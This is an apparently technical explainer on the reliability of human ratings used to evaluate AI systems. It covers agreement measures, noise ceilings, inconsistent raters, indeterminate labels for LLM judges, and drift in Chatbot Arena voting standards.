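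How ties are counted can change the agreement rate more than changing the raters would. On MT-Bench, leaving out ties raised first-turn agreement between humans from 63% to 81%. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, keeps ties but gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and another picks a winner. Agreement among its experts was 70.8% on this measure. Two people choosing at random among the three options (either answer or a tie) would score 56% with half credit, compared with 33% if only exact matches counted, so the 70.8% is not directly comparable with the 63% from MT-Bench.

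Merging labels cannot reduce raw agreement, but it can reduce kappa. Suppose the second pair of raters in the worked example had chosen between "A is much better", "A is slightly better" and "B is better". Suppose also that they agreed on "much" 40 times, on "slightly" 35 times and on B 5 times, and that each rater's other choices of A were split evenly between "much" and "slightly". Their raw agreement would be 80% and their kappa 0.67. Merging the two A labels would leave raw agreement at 80% but lower kappa to 0.22, because it would discard the raters' perfect agreement about how much better A was when they both chose A. Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement on the labels they will use in the final analysis.

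Dropping ratings can have an even larger effect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to choose the better of two answers and say how much better it was. Weighted kappa for the original ratings was 0.489. Keeping only the three closest ratings for each comparison, and removing the 10% of comparisons where even those were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Also removing comparisons with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878.

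Keeping the closest ratings would create agreement even if people answered at random. If three people toss coins and the evaluator keeps two who match, the remaining pair always agrees. Filtering can still make sense for training data because it removes examples with an unclear winner. But the 0.878 describes the filtered dataset, while the 0.489 is a better guide to how much raters would agree on new comparisons. The dropped comparisons also matter to anyone choosing between two similar systems, because their answers will often be hard to separate.

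Reviewing ratings can raise agreement too. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a related dataset of individual scores, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks that included at least two human reviews of every rating. *RupeeBias* avoids this by calculating agreement before its raters discuss or revise their ratings.

### The agreement ceiling

To derive the ceiling that noise in a panel's ratings puts on a judge, treat each rating as the item's true score plus an independent error. The true score here means the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, which need not be objectively correct. If V_T is the variance of true scores across items and V_E is the variance of the errors, the reliability of one rating is:

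R_1 = V_T / (V_T + V_E)

Averaging k ratings leaves V_T unchanged but divides V_E by k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_k = V_T / (V_T + V_E/k) = kR_1 / (1 + (k − 1)R_1)

An ideal judge's scores would equal the true scores. Their covariance with the panel's average is V_T, because the errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing V_T by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores gives their correlation:

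V_T / √(V_T × (V_T + V_E/k)) = √R_k

The square root of R_k is the agreement ceiling. With R_1 = 0.5 and three raters, R_k is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87.

| Reliability of one rating | Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Agreement ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

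A judge whose correlation with the three-person panel is 0.70 is therefore closer to ideal than 0.70 suggests. Dividing 0.70 by the ceiling gives 0.81, an estimate of the judge's correlation with the true scores. A typical human rater's expected correlation with the average of three other people is √(R_1 × R_k) = 0.61, so the judge does better than a typical single rater but is still below the ceiling.

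The gap between a typical rater and the ceiling grows with the size of the panel. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained people rated the fluency of language learners. The ceiling for predicting their average rating was 0.99, but one rater's correlation with that average was about 0.6. A paper that reports "human-level" performance should therefore state whether it means matching one rater or reaching the ceiling.

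The judge's own inconsistency lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates this limit as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the panel's reliability is 0.75 and the judge's is 0.8, the highest expected correlation between their scores is 0.77.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman–Brown formula on 353 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They twice collected 13 new ratings for every pair. Agreement between the two sets was 0.57 with one rating per pair and 0.94 with the average of all 13. The formula predicted the results closely from only two ratings per pair. However, it applies to averages, and they know of no equivalent for majority votes.

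The formula can also estimate one rater's reliability from a panel's. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. The reliability of their average score was 0.957, which corresponds to about 0.65 for one student. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, the panel's reliability was 0.899, which corresponds to only about 0.43 for one student. The combined figure of 0.957 is therefore a poor guide to how reliably one person would score open-ended answers.

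When items have different numbers of ratings, an evaluator can estimate the noise in each item's average separately. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) subtracts the average of these noise variances from the total variance of the item averages, divides by the total variance and takes the square root. This gives a ceiling on the correlation a model can be expected to reach with the item averages. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each. For a model that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech, the correlation over all clips was 0.87 and the ceiling was 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70. Noisier ratings alone would have lowered the correlation to about 0.64, so the model also did worse on these clips.

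A ceiling can be very uncertain when reliability is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.093 for workers' ratings averaged by occupation, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30, but the paper's uncertainty range for the underlying correlation corresponds to ceilings from about 0.14 to 0.40. The derivation assumes that raters make independent errors. If they all favour long answers, the formula counts that preference as part of the true score, and a judge can get closer to the ceiling by favouring long answers too.

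### Agreement in published datasets

The first large general-purpose preference datasets for RLHF appeared in 2022 and 2023. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes low-quality data in two of them, HH-RLHF and Open Assistant, partly to limited quality control of crowdworkers and volunteers. Its own dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people, with specialists for science and code, but the ratings were filtered in much the same way as its predecessor's.

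Recent studies have given raters a wide range of tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters compared conversations by AI caregivers for people with dementia. Raters in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) chose one of four labels, including two kinds of tie. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), experts graded answers against a reference answer. Raters in *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) judged whether a model had refused to help with research misconduct, and specialists in *MKA* (2026) checked professional work against pass-or-fail criteria.

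| Source | Items | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Pairs of arguments | Several | 56% raw, alpha 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Pairs of chatbot answers | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.49 before filtering |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 pairs of conversations | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 100 pairs | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |
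| Han and colleagues | 1,994 answers with references | 3 | Average Cohen's kappa 0.80, alpha 0.79 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 1,000 responses | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs of chatbot answers | 3 to 5, closest 3 kept | Weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering |
| *MKA* | Pass-or-fail criteria | 3 | 99.8% raw, Fleiss' kappa 0.996 |

Agreement tends to be higher when raters can check an answer against a reference or a specific criterion. The table can't show how much of the difference is due to the task, because the studies also used different raters and measures. *MKA* selected mainly factual, quantitative and structural requirements for its specialists to check, so their near-perfect agreement may not extend to judgments of whether work is persuasive or well written.

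A reference solution doesn't guarantee close agreement either. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people graded answers to business questions that had solutions from instructors. Only 46.7% of the pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe kappa in terms that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions, and James notes that not all researchers accept them. Agreement between the two raters who were each correct 90% of the time would drop from "substantial" to "fair" just because one label became rarer. Researchers also apply the same terms to weighted and prevalence-adjusted kappas, which can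 be much higher for the same ratings.

The agreement needed depends on how the labels will be used. If one person's label determines whether an answer is safe to show patients, a kappa of 0.6 may be far too low. The same kappa could be adequate for comparing two systems over thousands of answers, because independent errors largely average out if they don't favour one system.

High agreement does not prove validity either. The *SummEval* crowdworkers agreed with one another, but their ratings could not be used to rank the systems. James warns that tight deadlines can push raters towards superficial judgments and increase agreement for the wrong reasons. Experts with the same training may also miss the same problems.

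## Separating careless answers, absent opinions and real disagreement

Low agreement shows that raters gave different answers, but not why. Suppose five people score a chatbot's refusal to discuss a politician and give scores from 1 to 5. One may not have read the reply, another may not care, and a third may have taken "helpful" to mean "polite". The other two may really disagree about whether chatbots should discuss politicians. Clearer instructions could help the third rater, but they won't settle the disagreement between the last two.

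### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference but has to choose. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artefact results from a faulty task or from a rater who misunderstood or barely read it. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if the rater hasn't fully settled on it.

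| Type | Test that can help identify it | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Show the same item again later | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Ask the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Swap the order of the answers; compare how groups read the criterion | Fix the task or screen the raters |
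| Genuine preference | Check that the answer survives the other tests | Keep it, even if other raters disagree |

Comparing how groups read a criterion takes the most work, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass the other tests. In one method, called differential item functioning, the evaluator matches raters from two groups who give similar scores overall, then looks for items that one group still scores higher. If those items are all blunt but informative answers, the groups probably understand "helpful" differently. Interviews with 10 to 20 raters can help confirm this.

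The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who published research in the 1960s on people's unstable answers to political questions. Later survey researchers argued that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results shift considerably when a survey offers "don't know". Preference tasks can similarly offer "cannot judge", as long as raters lose nothing by choosing it.

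Research on constructed preferences owes much to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who described preference reversals with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971. In a preference reversal, people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each one separately. Pairwise votes and scores from the same careful raters can therefore put two AI answers in opposite orders. Wording also affects what people choose, as when they hear about a 90% survival rate rather than the equivalent 10% mortality rate.

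An unstable answer can still contain information. Someone who picks A under 75% of a question's wordings has a weak preference for A, and averaging over wordings will recover it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning for constructed preferences but reject it for non-attitudes, where there is no underlying preference to recover, and for answers that just follow the order of the options on the screen.

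### Asking the same question again

For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, people chatted with language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. In about half of these, the two replies differed, which could justify different scores. Only 44 cases involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model.

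The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and the researchers considered this a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

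All 44 cases failed the same test, so the test could not sort them into types. The researchers sorted them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Because the 44 cases include only people who changed their scores, they can't show how many PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The share of PRISM pairs with scores at least 15 points apart is also uncertain. The paper gives 20% in its main analysis and about 55% in a check on a much larger set of pairs.

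Items with an obvious answer can help separate carelessness from a lack of opinion. In one PRISM exchange, the model only repeated the user's message, and the same person scored this reply twice, as 47 and as 1. The 47 suggests the person had not read it properly. By contrast, a rater who always gives such failures a low score but scores greetings erratically is probably paying attention and has no real preference about greetings.

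For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. At $0.50 per rating, adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 ratings would raise its cost from $5,000 to $5,250. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few for fine comparisons. A rater who would give the same answer 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 62% to 98% on 20 repeats.

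### A repeat test after three days

People's judgments can change even when they have a personal stake in the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the model had personal information about the participant for one answer but not the other. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

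| First choice | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

This test is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable, though it makes sense that they would be. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 75% for "slightly better", even before accounting for all the choices coming from ten people.

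These figures also limit how well any judge can predict a single choice. Suppose that a person leans towards one answer and picks it with probability p on each occasion. The two choices match if both follow the lean or both go against it:

P(same choice) = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73.9% implies a p of about 0.85, and 58.6% implies about 0.71. A judge that always chose the answer each person leaned toward would therefore match about 85% of "much better" choices and 71% of "slightly better" ones. These estimates are rough because they assume that all leans are equally strong and ignore people who switched to "about the same".

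Because "slightly better" choices were less stable, the researchers left them out when they trained and tested a model to predict people's preferences. Its accuracy was 72.8% on the remaining 291 comparisons. But 382 of the 673 choices that favoured one side were "slightly better", so the result doesn't show how well the model predicts slight preferences, which were more common.

### Asking in different words

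In PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. It contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, and found three. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

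These results depend on one researcher's judgment that the prompts are equivalent. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, and an engineer might not consider these equally dangerous. A follow-up survey with new wordings had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points.

Four other pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a description of animal abuse the user wanted. In 7.9% of these comparisons, people scored the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Such reversals are better evidence of a problem than differences alone. In its broadest count, the paper classes 240 of 673 comparisons as inconsistent because the scores were at least 15 points apart. But in about 106 of those, people scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers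 expected.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both results would matter to anyone who uses harm ratings as ground truth, but neither comes from a repeat test.

The researchers measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm:

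inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the same person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts within a theme can deserve different scores. If one person gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods, and another gives both 95, the ratio makes the first look less consistent, even though they may have read the prompts more carefully. In the rewording test, the researchers expected raters to make this kind of distinction.

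The more consistent half of raters, those with below-median inconsistency ratios, gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than the other half's. If both halves rated the same prompts equally often, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts, but if 17 is 18.6% of them, there were about 91. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many verdicts change simply because the pool is smaller and different.

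Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters' errors don't average out in a large dataset, as random errors would, because these raters also judged prompts to be less harmful. That would be a serious problem if their answers were mostly noise. However, someone who considers almost everything in a theme very harmful will have both a high average and a small spread, which could explain at least part of the pattern. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then remove people who are more lenient or who make finer distinctions.

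Age, sex, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter probably doesn't exclude one demographic group, though it may still exclude a point of view. Having lenient raters score the same items again a week later can help show whether it does. If they give the same lenient scores, those scores probably reflect their views, and removing them changes whose judgment the evaluation represents. If their scores change at random, the case for removing them is stronger. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model trained on the data.

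### Items with more than one acceptable rating

Some items divide even careful raters because the criterion allows more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can also occur within a single rater, who may find several answers acceptable. Most rating tasks hide it by using forced choice, which makes raters pick one option. The alternative is to let them mark every option they consider acceptable, which produces a response set.

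Suppose a user shares a poem and asks for brutal feedback, and the chatbot replies, "A goldfish has a better ear for rhythm." Ten raters must decide whether the reply is toxic. It is an insult, but the user asked for one. Three raters think only "toxic" is acceptable, three think only "not toxic" is, and four would accept either. If those four choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, the label is "not toxic" by seven votes to three. If they choose "toxic", the label is "toxic" by seven to three, even though the raters' opinions about the reply are the same in both cases.

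Evaluators can't tell from forced-choice votes alone which labels each rater would accept. Suppose ten raters vote seven to three for "not toxic". It's possible that all ten would accept "toxic" and seven of them would also accept "not toxic", or that only three would accept "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings determine raters' response sets, meaning all the options each rater considers reasonable, only if the task tells raters what to do when several options apply. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable. When raters compare two answers, the task can include a clearly defined tie option.

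### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two LLM judges for a filter that should remove any reply that at least half of people would accept as toxic. The evaluator asks each judge about the goldfish reply ten times.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Forced-choice result | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3 | 3 | 4 | Not toxic, 7 to 3 | 70% |
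| Judge A | 3 | 3 | 4 | Toxic, 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Judge B | 1 | 9 | 0 | Not toxic, 9 to 1 | 10% |

Judge B matches the human majority under forced choice, so standard validation would favour it. But 70% of the raters accept "toxic", so the filter should remove the reply. Judge A would remove it and Judge B would keep it. Judge A does worse under forced choice only because it resolves uncertain cases in the opposite direction from the human raters.

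Comparing response sets avoids this mistake. The human raters and Judge A each accept "toxic" 70% of the time and "not toxic" 70% of the time, so the squared differences add up to 0. Judge B accepts "toxic" 10% of the time and "not toxic" 90% of the time, so its error is (0.7 − 0.1)² + (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.40. The evaluator would average this error over all items and choose the judge with the lowest average.

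In experiments with nine LLMs and 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation can select a judge that performs as much as 31% worse than one selected with response sets. An earlier version of their work reported a relative loss of 34% in decision consistency in a case study of toxic comments. Decision consistency is the share of comments for which the judge and the human response sets lead to the same decision to keep or remove. Standard validation selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.55, over Mistral Small, which scored 0.84.

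This loss depends on the researchers' assumption that 30% of the human raters who did not choose a toxic label would also have accepted "toxic". The raters had given only forced-choice answers, so nobody had asked them this. If none would have accepted it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher decision consistency, at 0.61 compared with 0.06 for Mistral Small. The experiments on the 11 tasks also used assumed human response sets, varied over a range based on how the LLMs behaved. They show that forced choice can select the wrong judge, but not how often it does so in practice.

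An evaluator can replace the assumption with data by asking people to rate some items both ways. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Marking every acceptable option may be easier for raters when there are only two or three options, but it takes more effort when there are many.

### Combining ratings that disagree

Majority vote works well when an item has a correct answer that raters sometimes miss. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. Majority verdicts are much less stable when people hold different views. If 60% of a population considers a reply acceptable, a random panel of five will have a majority against the reply 32% of the time. Two such panels will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time, even if every rater is careful and consistent.

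In adjudication, the raters discuss an item until they agree, or an expert decides. This is useful when one rater has noticed a false claim that the others missed, because a majority vote would overrule that rater. But adjudication takes time, and the most senior or persuasive person may determine the result. When the dispute is about values, adjudication can replace the panel's range of views with one person's opinion. Publishing the original ratings alongside the final labels lets readers see how much adjudication changed the results.

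An evaluator can also keep the full distribution of ratings and compare it with a judge's answers over repeated runs. If 60% of people rate a response "acceptable", a judge that does so in 45% of runs is closer to the human distribution than one that always does, even though only the second matches the majority. This approach needs more raters, because the margin of error around 60% is about 43 percentage points with five raters and about 10 with 100. The distribution also includes careless answers and non-attitudes, so the evaluator still has to look for those first.

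When only old forced-choice ratings are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing distributions of ratings instead of majority labels. To turn a distribution into a yes-or-no decision, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. A filter for a children's service might remove a reply if 20% of raters call it toxic, while a forum for adults might require 50%.

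## Tracking changes in raters' standards over time

If a forum removes every chatbot reply that at least half of its raters call toxic, it will remove more replies when the raters become stricter, even if the chatbot stays the same. Ratings alone don't show whether the raters or the chatbot changed. Suppose a company surveys users about its chatbot, and the share who find its answers acceptable falls from 80% to 70% in a year. The company may have made the model worse, but there are three other possible explanations.

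| What may have changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The provider updates the model but keeps its name | Use a dated version or saved answers |
| The prompts | Users move from trivia to tax questions | Reuse old prompts or compare similar ones |
| The pool of raters | Enthusiasts sign up first and sceptics later | Follow the same people |
| The raters' own standard | Someone who used to accept vague answers now wants sources | See what remains after the other three checks |

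Drift means that verdicts change over time although the outputs have not. It can happen because the pool of raters has changed or because the raters' standards have. Recruiting or weighting raters to restore the old mix can correct for a change in the pool, but it won't help if the same people have become stricter.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues looked for drift in votes from Chatbot Arena. They kept only votes in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose weights anyone can download. They excluded names such as gemini-pro, which could point to a different model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024.

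Arena kept changing which pairs it showed, so the months aren't comparable even when the models are frozen. For example, voters might reject both answers 10% of the time for a strong pair of models and 30% of the time for a weak pair. If the strong pair accounts for 80% of the votes in January and the weak pair accounts for 80% in June, the overall rejection rate rises from 14% to 26%, although nobody has become stricter.

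Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with fixed effects, which give each pair its own baseline:

"both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023 + error

The left side is 1 if the voter clicked "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change. In the imaginary example, β would be zero.

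| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Voters became more likely to reject both answers and less likely to pick a winner, while ties barely changed. When they did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Given the uncertainty, the stronger model's share could have moved by about 1.9 points in either direction over those seven and a half months, which is small compared with the rise of about 14 points in rejections.

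The figure of 1.71 points a month mostly describes 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes. The total rise over the 15 months was 17.8 points by the month-by-month estimates, compared with about 26 if the monthly figure is multiplied by 15. The trend also comes from many overlapping comparisons, since half of the votes were on pairs that Arena showed for about two months or less. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

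A simpler comparison, without a regression, shows a change in the same direction. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The evidence that relative choices are stable is weaker for 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it from December. Voters may have become less careful, or some of the stronger models may have got worse without a change in their version names. The data from that time also covers few votes and few models, so the fall may not reflect voters in general. Even in 2024, the average could have stayed flat while the shares for individual pairs of models moved in opposite directions.

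### Returning voters and newcomers

If sceptics had replaced enthusiasts on Arena, the average verdict would have become harsher without any voter changing their mind. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each voter a baseline too. Among the 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Among voters who judged the same pair more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, but this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is less precise.

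Newcomers also became harsher. When only each voter's first recorded vote was counted, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair. Newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to do so than newcomers in May 2023. The later newcomers may have used better chatbots elsewhere before they came to Arena.

However, a "voter" in this data is a network address, which several people in an office can share, and one person can have several addresses. A regular visitor who connects from a new address therefore looks like a newcomer. Voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month, so if returning visitors made up a growing share of apparent newcomers, they could explain part of the difference between arrival months.

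The votes don't show why people became harsher. Voters may have raised the quality they were willing to accept, or they may have learned to notice flaws they used to miss. Better models could plausibly have raised expectations, but Arena's average model rating rose almost in a straight line over the same months, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. Seeing a strong model in one contest did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests any such effect builds up slowly.

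### Prompts, servers and page design

Harder prompts could also explain the rise in rejections. Arena's log contains no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language, length and whether it involves code or maths. LMSYS also had an LLM tag every prompt for features such as complexity and creativity. Adjusting for all of these lowered the trend only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Among easy English prompts in single-turn conversations, the trend was 1.30 points a month. Rejections also rose in each of the seven most common languages.

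These adjustments can't rule out unrecorded changes in the prompts, because the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the unrecorded features would have to matter to account for the trend, assuming that they biased it as strongly as the recorded ones. If all features together explained 10% of the variation, the trend would fall to about 0.98 points a month. It would reach zero if they explained 23%.

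A frozen model can still behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. The researchers checked for such changes by tracking the length of each model's answers. Answer length stayed stable for only eight of 40 models. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by almost 6% a month, while those from Claude 3 Opus shrank by about 3%. Different prompts may explain some of these changes. In comparisons where both models' answers were stable in length, rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month.

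Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period. Comparing only votes cast between the same two consecutive changes gave a trend of 1.03 points a month. Repeating this with only the eleven largest changes gave 2.61. Rejections did not jump more at these large changes than at comparison dates. Leaving out the final week, when traffic surged and rejections jumped, gave a trend of 1.56.

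All 28 versions of the analysis found a rise, with estimates ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and 27 were statistically significant. The direction is much more certain than the size. Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so their votes can't show whether the general public also became harsher. It is also unclear whether the rise continued after August 2024, when the log ends.

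### Re-anchoring with frozen references

An evaluator can measure drift by including a frozen reference, an unchanged model or answer that people judge again in each period. Re-anchoring then subtracts the change in verdicts on the references from the change in verdicts on the system:

adjusted change = change for the system − change for the frozen references

Suppose that voters rejected a model's answers 15% of the time last year and 25% this year, and that rejections of frozen pairs rose by 9.5 points over the same period. The adjusted change is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 points, so nearly all of the model's apparent decline comes from harsher judging.

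The subtraction adds the references' sampling error to the model's. With 1,000 independent votes per year on each of the model and the references, and references that started at a similar rejection rate, the margin of error around the 0.5 would be about 5 points, so the model could have become noticeably worse or better. With 10,000 votes per year on each, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

Chen and colleagues tested re-anchoring on 18 frozen models that had many votes. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, so a platform that tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 unchanged models were getting worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift. This reduced the average trend in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction removed most of the average trend but did not work for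 every model, since rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

This correction works only if the drift affects the system and the references equally. If programmers have become stricter while people asking for poems have not, references that answer mostly poetry prompts will undercorrect a coding assistant's score. The references should therefore be tested with a similar mix of prompts and raters, in the same weeks. Chen and colleagues found that votes in the same week tended to be correlated. Ignoring this correlation would have made their main estimate look more than twice as precise as it was.

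A reference model's rejection rate also shouldn't be close to 0% or 100%. If people already reject 95% of a model's answers, its score has little room to get worse, so it will hide drift. A rate near zero causes the same problem. Across all of Arena's votes, "both are bad" made up 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the later month would have scored about 78% against one from the earlier month. Subtracting the estimated drift of 17.8 points from 20.6% suggests that voters applying the May 2023 standard would have rejected both answers in only about 3% of the August 2024 votes. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the range includes impossible negative values. The calculation shows that the raw rate hid a large improvement, but it is too imprecise to give its exact size.

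Frozen models still receive new prompts, so saved prompt-answer pairs are a stricter reference. They also remain available after a company retires a model. Voters last saw gpt-4-0314 on Arena in June 2024, for instance. An evaluator who has to replace a reference can collect ratings on the old and new ones during the same period, which links the ratings from before and after the change.

A company needs the re-anchored score to tell whether its model has changed. To tell whether customers are satisfied, it should use the raw score, because customers who now expect more really are less satisfied. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both scores. They also suggest asking voters which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable, so that a voter who thinks both are bad can still say which is better.

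### Which changes count as revision?

People sometimes change their verdicts for good reasons, so drift is not always an error to subtract. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied changes in moral judgments by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including time on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of dependent children.

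Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their most common choice. The rate was lower when nearly all the features favoured one patient and higher when the features conflicted.

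These figures can't get very high, even if raters answer at random. Someone who saw a comparison six times and tossed a coin each time would go against their more common choice only 34% of the time on average. An instability of 20% corresponds to giving the same answer on two occasions about 68% of the time.

The instability percentage doesn't distinguish revision from noise. If one person answers A, A, A, B, B, B and another answers A, B, A, B, A, B, both have an instability of 50%. Someone who has reconsidered should answer more like the first person and be able to say what changed, so it is worth storing the order of the answers as well as the number of changes.

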